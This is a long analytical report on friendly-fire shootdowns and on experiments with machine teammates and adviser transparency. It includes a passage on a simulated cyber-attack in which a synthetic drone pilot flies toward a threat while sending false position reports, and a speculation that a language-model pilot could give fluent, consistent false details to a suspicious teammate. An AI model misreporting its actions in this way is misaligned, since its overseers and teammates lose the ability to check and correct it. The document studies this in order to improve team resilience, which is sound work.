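The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, together with distractions in the control room. A calculation with invented figures shows how much that belief matters.

Suppose ten friendly jets and one cruise missile approach a ship in one night, and the missile never answers an IFF query. If the system misses 2% of friendly jets, an average of 0.2 jets will appear silent, along with the missile. The probability that a silent contact is the missile is then 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%. If a fault makes the system miss half the jets, an average of five will appear silent, and the probability drops to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The operator sees the same symbol in both cases, and has to know how well the IFF system is working to interpret it correctly.

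The crew did not know that its IFF was failing, and it also wrongly believed that all the jets had landed. It therefore had no reason to think that a contact with no IFF response might be friendly. Either mistake alone might have led a crew to fire. A crew that knew jets were still in the air might have trusted the faulty IFF, while one that knew about the fault might still have thought there were no friendly aircraft left to misidentify.

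The Gettysburg's crew trusted the absence of a label, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had trusted a wrong one. This mistake is easier to make because a missing label does not look like something that needs checking. A crew could guard against it by showing the IFF system's status on the same display as the tracks, reporting that status at every watch handover, and regularly querying an aircraft whose identity is certain. Testers can introduce an IFF fault during a trial to see whether the crew notices.

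### "Stop shooting at us"

The crew of the first jet watched the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was heading for a drone they had been looking for. They realised they were the target only when the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They had taken for granted that the ship knew who they were. The commander of a Navy helicopter who saw the missile told investigators there had been no warning before the shot.

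The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then a second missile. They used their afterburners to get away and considered ejecting, but the missile's motor burned out and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them (100 feet, according to The Aviationist). The Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

At 23:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed blue symbols, which stand for friendly units, in place of a track that had been wrongly identified as a cruise missile. One of the victims then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." So at about the time of the first shot, at least one screen in the strike group was close to correct and a victim was reporting the error, but this information still had to reach someone who would act on it.

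The call, as Air Force Times quotes it, contains no call sign, position or track number. A listener would have had to work out who was speaking, which ship was firing and which symbol on the screen was the speaker's aircraft. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders recognised the danger too late to save the first jet.

Word of the mistake spread over the following minutes. Some people called for a ceasefire, but TWZ reports that others ignored those calls or did not hear them. For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the strike group staff's watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

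An immediate order might not have prevented the attack on the second jet. The two launches were about a minute apart, so most of the five minutes came after the second launch. To prevent that launch, the staff would have had to understand the call and get an order to the cruiser within seconds. But even a late order could have protected the third jet and any others still returning.

The wording of the order could also have mattered. In US air defence, "hold fire" means a crew should stop missiles already in flight if possible, while "cease fire" allows them to continue to their targets. People need to practise using such phrases before they have to choose between them in a few seconds.

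The investigators found that, despite the limited time, the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

### Crew errors and equipment faults

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The summary mentions no technical fault. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, although the same article lists malfunctions of the IFF system and the E-2D's radar.

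The investigation, as TWZ quotes it, does not support that claim. The investigators named the ship's faulty IFF, the CEC network and the PPLI problem alongside the watch team's poor proficiency when explaining why the captain's decision to fire was wrong. When the Navy released the findings, a senior officer told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. A second officer said that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up "across the board".

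The Navy nevertheless had good reasons to stress the human failures. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and if the IFF problem was as widespread as the officer said, many of them presumably had it. Only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly fighter, so a faulty IFF system was evidently not enough on its own to cause such a loss.

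Counting shootdowns understates how often crews misidentify aircraft, because some shots miss. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired missiles at a US Reaper drone, and Business Insider reports that they missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Navy spent the $55 million on deficiencies throughout the fleet, some of which may have had nothing to do with that night. The spending shows that the Navy took the faults seriously, but not how much they contributed to the shootdown.

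On balance, the public summary is misleading because it leaves out the equipment. With a working IFF system, both jets would probably have appeared as friends, and the crew's confusion about the return plan might have done no harm. More training would not have restored the missing replies, although it might have taught the crew to doubt what their absence meant. The most damaging fact was that the new watch team did not know about the fault. This was both an equipment failure and a human one, because the defect became dangerous when people did not tell the new team about it.

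Investigators also found that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. That criticism is fair for those who knew how often the IFF failed, but harsher on those who had just come on watch.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he signed off on the investigation that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from the state of its equipment and the proficiency of its people. A reviewer could have found each problem tolerable on its own, because ships often sail with faulty equipment and crews often have less joint training than they want. But an IFF fault is much more dangerous on a ship whose crew has not learned when its own aircraft will return.

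The Navy blacked out the names of those it held responsible and any penalties. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says that the Navy relieved him of his post, while Station HYPO says he was not fired but left in an ordinary change of command.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The next known losses of US fighters to friendly fire in the region came on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, when three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

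The statement did not identify the weapon, and early speculation focused on ground-based missiles. By the next day, unnamed people familiar with the case were pointing to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) reports that sources told the Wall Street Journal a single pilot had fired three missiles.

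In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three jets. The Congressional Research Service's later tally, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), cites CENTCOM and lists them only as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait. A Kuwaiti fighter is the most likely explanation. It fits the damage to one F-15E, which lost both tail fins, apparently to a missile from behind.

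The reason for the mistake is still unclear. An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. The Journal's source said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when they saw the jets approaching on radar. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' IFF transponders were on or whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried them.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query an aircraft electronically and, if they get no friendly reply, identify it by eye. The former pilot found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft, and thought a heat-seeking missile had probably hit the jets from behind. If so, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to check by eye. A faulty IFF reply could then explain why the Kuwaiti pilot became suspicious, but not why he or she fired three times.

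### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

A US Air Force F-16 went down off the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drones and missiles had threatened merchant ships and US forces near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The Pentagon said the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

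A US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, according to the Associated Press's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (2026). Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it was less clear whether a missile had struck the jet directly. CENTCOM has not said what type of aircraft fired, what its crew thought the F-16 was or what their displays showed.

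Earlier accounts conflicted. An unnamed US official had told the Washington Post that an Iranian surface-to-air missile might be responsible, and Iran's Mehr news agency also reported one. Mehr later withdrew its report, according to RadarOnline's *Trump and Pete Hegseth Face New Questions* (2026). Iran's military headquarters said another US F-16 had fired the missile. CENTCOM has since found that the shot came from a US aircraft, which confirms part of Iran's claim.

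Bianet's *Hürmüz Boğazı yakınlarında ABD F-16'sı düştü* (2026) reports that a spokesman for the Iranian headquarters also blamed a failure in US guidance and control systems. This is the only account of either 2026 incident that attributes part of the error to a machine, and it comes from the opposing side in the war, without published evidence. To support or rule out a machine's role, investigators would need to establish what identity the attackers' displays showed for each jet, and whether that label came from an IFF query, a data link or a person.

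## Experiments with a synthetic pilot: who tells whom what, and when

An inquiry into a shootdown can establish what each person said, but not how the same crew would have performed with a different machine or different reporting habits. To learn that, researchers need to observe many teams doing the same task. Arizona State University and the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute ran a series of these experiments, in which three-member teams flew a simulated reconnaissance drone. The US Navy's research office funded the experiments, and the Air Force Research Laboratory built a software pilot to fill one of the three roles.

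### Photographing one target

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes the task, in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer communicate only by typed messages. The navigator plans the route and knows the restrictions at each waypoint. The pilot controls speed and altitude. The photographer sets the camera and judges each picture against examples of good ones. An ordinary mission lasts 40 minutes and has 11 to 13 targets.

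Suppose the next target is a place called H-area. In the information step, the navigator tells the pilot its name, that it is a target, what speeds are allowed there and how close the aircraft must come. In the negotiation step, the photographer asks the pilot to climb because the camera settings require a height above 3,000 feet, and the two agree on an altitude that the restrictions allow. The photographer then takes the picture, checks it and gives feedback by telling both teammates that it is good. Without that feedback, the pilot has to guess whether to leave or go round again.

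Correct messages can still mislead if they arrive in the wrong order. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives an example from the instructions to participants. The navigator writes that the next waypoint is SEL, an exit point. The photographer then asks for an altitude above 3,000 feet, meaning at H-area, where the aircraft still is. The navigator then adds that there are no restrictions, meaning at SEL. A pilot who reads these in order may apply the 3,000 feet to SEL and then wonder why the navigator says there is no limit. The instructions told navigators to put everything about a waypoint in one message, and photographers to name the waypoint in every request.

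Chat also adds delay. In a baseline study of 20 all-human teams, half used voice and half used chat. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to notice and open a chat message. Voice and chat teams did not differ significantly in performance, but teams with shorter delays performed better.

### Pushing and pulling

Pushing means giving a teammate information before the teammate asks for it, and pulling means asking for it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) count status updates, suggestions and plans as pushes, and inquiries and repeated requests as pulls. The anticipation ratio is the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls, so a team with 30 pushes and 20 pulls has a ratio of 1.5.

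Pushing information saves the receiver from having to ask and wait for an answer, but the sender has to know what the receiver will need and when. To pull information, people only need to know what they themselves lack. Researchers therefore take a high ratio of pushes to pulls as a sign that teammates anticipate one another's needs. The sign is imperfect because useless updates would also raise the ratio, and sometimes it is better to ask. The crew of the USS Gettysburg, for example, needed to ask whether any jets were still in the air.

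### Telling people that the pilot is a machine

All 20 teams in the first experiment had a human pilot, an ordinary participant who flew the drone from a separate room. The researchers told the navigators and photographers in ten teams that the pilot was a computer program, while those in the other ten knew it was a person.

Mission scores in the two groups were almost identical. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported an early impression that people ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely, but the final data showed no significant difference in the number of messages. Teams with a supposed machine made more suggestions, 696 against 511, with the difference coming mainly from two of the five missions. They also liked the pilot more and reported a lighter workload by the end. Cooke and colleagues interpreted the extra suggestions as a wish to control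 the automation. Demir and colleagues reported that the teams that knew their pilot was human planned more and photographed targets more efficiently.

It is uncertain how many of the participants who were told that the pilot was synthetic believed it. Asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes, though the question itself may have prompted that answer. The two accounts also describe the comparison group differently. The 2016 report says that these participants thought the pilot was somewhere else, while the 2019 paper says that they had met the pilot while signing consent forms. If they had met the pilot, familiarity could explain why they planned better.

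### A software pilot with human teammates

In the second experiment, the Air Force's program flew the drone. Its developers had built it on ACT-R, a software model of human thinking, and given it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Ten teams flew with the program, ten with an inexperienced human pilot, and ten with an experimenter as pilot, who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moments.

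| Average result | Software pilot | Inexperienced human | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries, first and last mission | 5.5, then 5.8 | 14.2, then 7.4 | 17.9, then 12.7 |

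Teams with the program had a mission score 44 points higher than teams with an inexperienced person, but the difference was not significant. The program's teams were significantly less efficient at targets. For each target, teams started with 1,000 points and lost one for every second the aircraft spent near it, plus 200 for a bad or missed photograph, so slow exchanges directly lowered this score.

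In 120 trial runs with simple software partners before the experiment, the program averaged 889, more than the human pilots scored in the experiment itself. With human teammates, it averaged 608. Breakdowns may account for part of the drop, because in four missions the program stopped responding even to clear and timely messages. Still, the drop suggests that tests without people are not enough to justify approving a machine teammate.

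Teams with the trained experimenter did best on every performance measure. Their odds of coping with a surprise, such as a new target mid-mission, were about four times those of teams with an inexperienced pilot. They were the only group whose mission scores rose significantly with practice. The experimenters were more skilled pilots as well as better communicators, so some of the advantage may have come from their flying.

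### How one member can make a team passive

Demir and colleagues attribute the program's weakness to its design, which let it ask for what it needed but gave it little information about what its teammates needed or when. Such a pilot would ask for a missing speed limit but wouldn't warn the photographer that the aircraft will arrive too low.

People adjust to such a pilot. The navigator learns that it will ask for whatever is missing and stops sending information early. The photographer receives few updates, so has less to plan with and sends fewer in return. The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that one member's communication habits spread to the others. This would explain why the program's teams sent the fewest status updates, and why their inquiries stayed flat while people in the other teams learned to supply information before anyone asked.

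The 2019 paper also reports that the program's teams pulled more information than they pushed. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 report's averages of about 15 status updates and fewer than six inquiries. It is safer to conclude that these teams exchanged less information of both kinds and changed little with practice.

The program understood English poorly, which may also have contributed. The researchers gave its teammates message templates and warned them against abbreviations and misspellings, since the program might not recognise "haere" as H-area. People who have to write this carefully may send fewer messages, regardless of how well the program anticipates their needs.

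### Measuring how rigidly a team communicates

The researchers also examined whether a team kept repeating the same pattern of communication. They noted which members sent a message in each minute of a mission. Two minutes match if the same members sent messages in both. Determinism is the percentage of matches that form part of a run, in which the next pair of minutes also matches.

Suppose that only the navigator writes in minute A, only the pilot in minute B and only the photographer in minute C. Three six-minute sequences contain the same amount of communication:

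- In A B C A B C, minute 1 matches minute 4, 2 matches 5, and 3 matches 6. All three matches form one run, so determinism is 100%.
- In A B C C A B, minutes 1 and 2 match minutes 5 and 6, which makes a run of two. The match between minutes 3 and 4 stands alone. Determinism is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.
- In A B C B A C, there are again three matches, but none continues into the next minute. Determinism is 0%.

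The measure does not reflect the content of messages, and it counts shared silence as repetition. In Demir and colleagues' example for the software pilot, determinism tended to be high when nobody was writing.

Their paper gives 77.6% for a team that thought its pilot was a machine and 46% for a comparison team. In the second experiment, the figures are 52% with the software pilot, 47% with the trained experimenter and 34% with an inexperienced human. Each figure is an illustration from one team, not a group average.

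The paper describes the software pilot's teams as rigid, the inexperienced pilots' teams as unstable, and the experimenters' teams as between the two. It concludes that a moderate amount of repetition works best. The evidence for this is thin because the groups' pilots also differed in skill. For the first experiment, Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference in determinism, although they analysed the order of senders and receivers instead of one-minute windows.

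### Lost displays, a confused pilot and a false position report

The third experiment was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden experimenter imitated the software pilot so that the researchers could introduce faults at chosen moments. Twenty teams flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Some faults removed information from a display. Others made the pilot misunderstand its teammates or fail to anticipate what they needed. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards a known threat while reporting that it was doing something else.

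Teams handled the cyber-attack worst. As the missions went on, they overcame more of the display faults but fewer of the pilot's failures. A blank display is easy to notice, and the team can work around it by asking someone who still has the data. A false position report looks like an ordinary message, so the team can detect it only by comparing it with other evidence, such as the bearing and course on another member's screen. The attack also came only once, in the busiest mission, so the teams had no chance to practise.

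Demir and colleagues compare a successful team with an unsuccessful one. Everyone in the successful team wrote more during each kind of fault, and the team overcame them all, including the attack. In the other team, the navigator sent no messages during the pilot's own failure, and the photographer did not respond properly to the attack.

The paper's text describes the successful team as more rigid than the unsuccessful one, but its figures give the successful team a determinism of 48% and the unsuccessful team 54%. Under the paper's definition, higher determinism means more rigidity, so the unsuccessful team was more rigid. This fits the paper's general finding that flexible teams coped better, so the mistake is probably in the text. A difference of six percentage points between two teams is weak evidence either way.

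### Training people to coordinate or to expect mistakes

Johnson and colleagues tested whether training could help, using 30 new teams of two participants and a hidden experimenter who played the "synthetic" pilot. In ten teams, the pilot demonstrated good coordination during a single practice mission by sending or requesting overdue information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The researchers told another ten teams that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and had them practise resending messages the pilot didn't answer. This aimed to calibrate their trust, or match it to the pilot's real reliability. The last ten teams received ordinary training.

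All the teams then flew five missions with the same pilot behaviour and the same faults. Those with coordination training had a higher anticipation ratio than both other groups. They also photographed targets more efficiently than the teams with ordinary training and overcame more of the pilot's failures. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment faults, where it made no difference, and trust training to help with the pilot's failures.

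Johnson and colleagues suggest that the equipment faults required improvisation. For example, when the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, the team had to relay them through the navigator, which no one had learned to do from faster routine exchanges.

Teams trained to expect mistakes reported steadier trust in the pilot on a single question, but a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. They also handled faults no better than teams with ordinary training. One reason may be that only the pilot could steer, so people who distrusted it had no alternative. Teams with coordination training ended with less trust in the pilot than the teams trained to expect mistakes, but coped better with its failures. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for watching how a team handles a fault.

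In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues examined the same 30 teams. Once the faults began, people pushed more information, especially from navigator to pilot, and trusted the pilot less. They may have pushed more because they were supervising a partner they no longer relied on, or because they had had more practice, since the mission without faults always came first. By Bhatti and colleagues' count, the scripted pilot never pushed information in return.

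### Matching knowledge or good interaction?

Researchers disagree about what these teams need most. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) sets out shared mental model theory, according to which teams coordinate better when their members have compatible understandings of the work and of one another, even if they don't all know the same things. The paper cites earlier research, including a 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, that linked this kind of team knowledge with coordination and performance.

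Cooke and colleagues defend a rival theory called interactive team cognition. In their view, a team's thinking consists of its interactions, so researchers should study who tells whom what, and when. A team whose members have all the knowledge they need will still fail if they don't share it in time.

The first drone experiment tested participants' knowledge directly by asking them, after the first and last missions, to rate how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "zoom" were related. The teams' scores improved over the missions, but their members' ratings did not become significantly more alike or more accurate. This favours the interaction theory, but only weakly, because there were just 20 teams and the researchers had to discard some of the ratings after listing one term twice and leaving out another.

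The training study is better evidence, because a 40-second change in one member's timing during a single mission affected how teams communicated afterwards. But a defender of shared mental models could reply that this effect came from knowledge, because the pilot's early requests taught people what it needed.

*Are you with me?* (2026) offers some support for shared models. It used a language model to find signs in each team's dialogue that members understood the situation differently. The team with more of these mismatches scored 5 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other scored 8. With only two teams, the difference could easily be due to chance.

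One theory suggests giving a machine a model of its teammates' jobs, and the other suggests giving it better rules about when to send a message. The software pilot was weak in both respects, so its failures cannot show which theory is better. Matching beliefs are certainly not enough, since people on the Gettysburg shared the mistaken belief that every jet had landed. Team members need to know enough about one another's work to send the right information, and to communicate often enough to find out when their beliefs are wrong.

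### Students, small groups and a limited vocabulary

The same research group ran all four experiments, using the same simulation. Most participants were students earning $10 an hour, with a few hours of practice and no lives at stake. Most comparisons involved ten teams per group, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so a finding of "no difference" is weak evidence that there was no effect. Only the second experiment used a working software pilot. In the other three, a person played the pilot, and in the two experiments with faults that person imitated a machine with very limited English.

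Language models can now usually understand the abbreviations and misspellings that the software pilot could not. None of the following studies repeats the drone experiments, but several test the same communication habits.

### What holds for language-model teammates

The best-supported finding is that machines adapt less to their partners than people do. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had people and AI systems guide a partner through a construction task. When both partners could see the same view, human helpers wrote less over successive trials, while the AI's messages hardly changed. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found a similar pattern in pairs of AI agents that had to identify items from each other's descriptions. The agents succeeded, but unlike human pairs, they did not shorten their descriptions or develop wording specific to their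 partner.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), communication about the task declined during a session between two people but stayed level between a person and an AI. This resembles the flat rate of inquiries in the software pilot's teams, though a language model can easily produce the extra text, while the person has to spend effort reading it.

AI systems are also still weak at asking for information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) scored how well participants sought information they needed from others. People scored 0.78 and the best AI system scored 0.32. The human baseline covered only five scenarios with three people in each, and an AI model did the scoring. The best system used GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced, so the gap may now be smaller.

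*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams with an AI member talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams, and suggests that this may have hurt their performance. *Collaborating with AI Agents*, however, found that people working on text and images exchanged more messages with an AI than with another person.

Unprompted help from a machine is not always better than help on request. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot that either waited to be addressed or joined in unprompted. Participants who had used language models before solved the first two puzzles faster with the robot that waited, but the fourth more slowly.

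A study of all-AI teams, *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), may explain when asking helps. Asking first improved the agents' predictions when only the asker knew which evidence was relevant. That advantage could disappear if a single compact message covered every likely need. In the drone task, the navigator could send a waypoint's few fixed restrictions without being asked, but the pilot would have to ask what altitude the photographer's camera settings required. Chu and Shen also found that agents sometimes received enough information but failed to use it correctly.

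Language models tend to send a lot at once. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), most models described an entire design in their first message, while people described it step by step. Pairs of AI systems reproduced the design more accurately than human-AI teams did, mainly because they got the proportions of its parts right. Sending everything at the start may work less well in a drone mission, where people are busy and the plan keeps changing.

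Newer machines may not be as rigid as the software pilot. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), members of a group chose numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, with feedback only on the group's result. Groups of language models kept switching their choices and overreacted to the feedback. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that human groups withstood disruptions better than groups of language models, even when the models could communicate. Neither study tested teams that mixed people and machines, but they suggest that a language-model pilot might cause trouble by changing its plans too readily.

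A false position report could also be harder to catch if the pilot were a language model. The synthetic pilot in the Arizona experiments had a script and a small vocabulary, but a language model could answer a suspicious navigator's questions with fluent, consistent details that were all wrong.

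## Experiments on how much a machine should explain

The synthetic pilot in the Arizona experiments told its teammates too little about what they would need. A machine that explains more gives people something to check, but they need time to read the explanation, and they may trust the machine more just because it explains itself. Researchers have tested these effects, mostly by having one person direct several simulated uncrewed vehicles with help from an adviser program that is sometimes wrong.

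### Plan, reasons and forecast

Many of these experiments use a US Army Research Laboratory model described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model is based partly on the three stages of situation awareness: noticing what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The three sample messages below are invented but resemble those in the experiments. They all concern the same recommendation, to search for an unidentified boat.

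| Level | What the machine shows | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed action | "Plan A: send Drone 2 to search the harbour entrance." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "Drone 2 is the fastest one available, and its infrared camera works in the dark." |
| 3 | Its forecast and how uncertain that is | "Drone 2 should arrive in 4 minutes with fuel for a 30-minute search. Fog may delay it; the effect is uncertain." |

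A display does not have to include every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that in urgent cases the operator may need only the plan and the forecast. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, reported that nobody had yet tested this idea.

The model does not aim to increase trust. If an explanation shows that a machine is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. Researchers therefore look at how people respond to good and bad advice:

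- **Correct acceptance** is following advice that is right.
- **Correct rejection** is overriding advice that is wrong.
- **Over-reliance** is following advice that is wrong.
- **Under-reliance** is overriding advice that is right.

An operator may also recognise bad advice but replace it with another bad plan, which Chen and colleagues count as a separate error. Most of the experiments offered only two plans, one of them right, so operators could not make this error.

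### The 2016 experiment and its successors

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test. College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission a simulated adviser recommended Plan A, with Plan B as the alternative. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan B was better because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

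| What the adviser showed | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara, though the plan-only figures are calculated from the reported gains. The last column averages them, weighted to match the experiment's five right recommendations for every three wrong ones. A student who accepted Plan A every time would have scored 63%, and students who saw only the plan did little better.

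Showing the adviser's reasons helped students both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Showing uncertainty raised correct acceptance by only two points but correct rejection by 14. Neither response time nor workload increased, and students trusted the adviser's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone. The result is encouraging, but each student's correct rejection rate for a given display is based on only three missions.

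Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the forecast and the uncertainty as separate steps. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), people again did best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to respond. The same review cites a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets with an automated aid. Information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the aid's sensors improved their classifications and raised their trust, but also slowed them down and added to their workload.

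### A detail that made people less careful

Wright and colleagues tested explanations on busier operators. Participants guided a convoy of crewed and robotic vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from their command. A program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how old the report was.

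People who saw the short reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than the other two groups, with no increase in workload. Adding the age of the report cancelled most of that benefit. People who saw both relied on RoboLeader about as uncritically as people who saw no reason, yet they reported the most trust.

The age of a report is hard to interpret, because fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. A detail that was easier to interpret might have done no harm. But in a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, explanations seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

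### Newer experiments: more agreement, not more scrutiny

These studies are now about a decade old, and newer ones use many more missions per person, which makes their rates more reliable. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, with 25 seconds in each to choose between two vehicles. The adviser was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the adviser gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed the adviser's calculations and how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle.

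With the fuller display, students accepted more good advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more, but they did not reject more of the bad advice.

This result may differ from that of Mercado and colleagues because the adviser made a different kind of mistake. In the 2016 experiment, the explanation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so it could show people what the adviser had considered and help them notice what was missing. In the 2024 experiment, the explanation repeated the adviser's mistake. If the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain was also missing from its graph, and a green border might mark the wrong vehicle as better. Students could catch the mistake only by comparing the graph with the map. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this account is plausible but untested.

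In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used a similar task with an adviser that was right 80% of the time. Fuller explanations made decisions faster but not more accurate. The researchers also let people choose which display to see, expecting them to read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it, but their decisions did not improve. Participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

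When the researchers pooled their experiments with this task, fuller explanations did improve accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The average benefit is real but too small or variable to appear in every experiment.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested extra information with and without a recommendation. More information made people faster and more trusting. It improved their decisions when it came with a recommendation, but without one, their trust rose and their decisions did not improve. The researchers had expected the information to help most when people had to decide without a recommendation.

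### Stating how confident the machine is

A confidence label is much quicker to read than an explanation. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned in training meant 90% or 60%. Overall, those who saw the label did no better than those who didn't. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

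An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had a better result: pilots who saw how confident an aid was about icing were less likely to follow its wrong advice. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. If such advice is right 60% of the time and there are only two options, an operator who rejects all of it will be wrong more often than one who accepts all of it. A low-confidence label gives the operator a reason to look more closely, but doesn't show what to look for.

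The way a machine states its confidence also matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks about fivefold. They recommend ranges or graphics over single probabilities.

### What five seconds can buy

Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the operator chooses between two options, one of which is right. The operator accepts 95% of the good advice and 60% of the bad. The operator therefore rejects 4 of the 80 good recommendations and accepts 12 of the 20 bad ones, making 16 errors. Accepting everything would produce 20 errors, so the human check reduces errors by only four.

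Now suppose an explanation lowers acceptance of bad advice from 60% to 30%. The operator accepts 6 bad recommendations instead of 12, and total errors fall to 10. If reading the explanation takes five seconds, 100 cases take 500 seconds longer, or about 83 seconds for each error prevented.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the cases the operator no longer has time for. At 30 seconds per decision, 100 cases took 50 minutes. At 35 seconds, the operator gets through about 86 cases in that time and makes 8.6 errors. If the adviser's recommendations take effect automatically in the other 14, another 2.8 will be wrong. The total is about 11 errors, still better than 16. But if every leftover case is a failure, such as an incoming missile that nobody engages, the total is about 23.

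An explanation may also make the operator readier to agree with everything. Suppose acceptance rises to 99% for good advice and 70% for bad:

| | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Total errors | Sensitivity (d′) |
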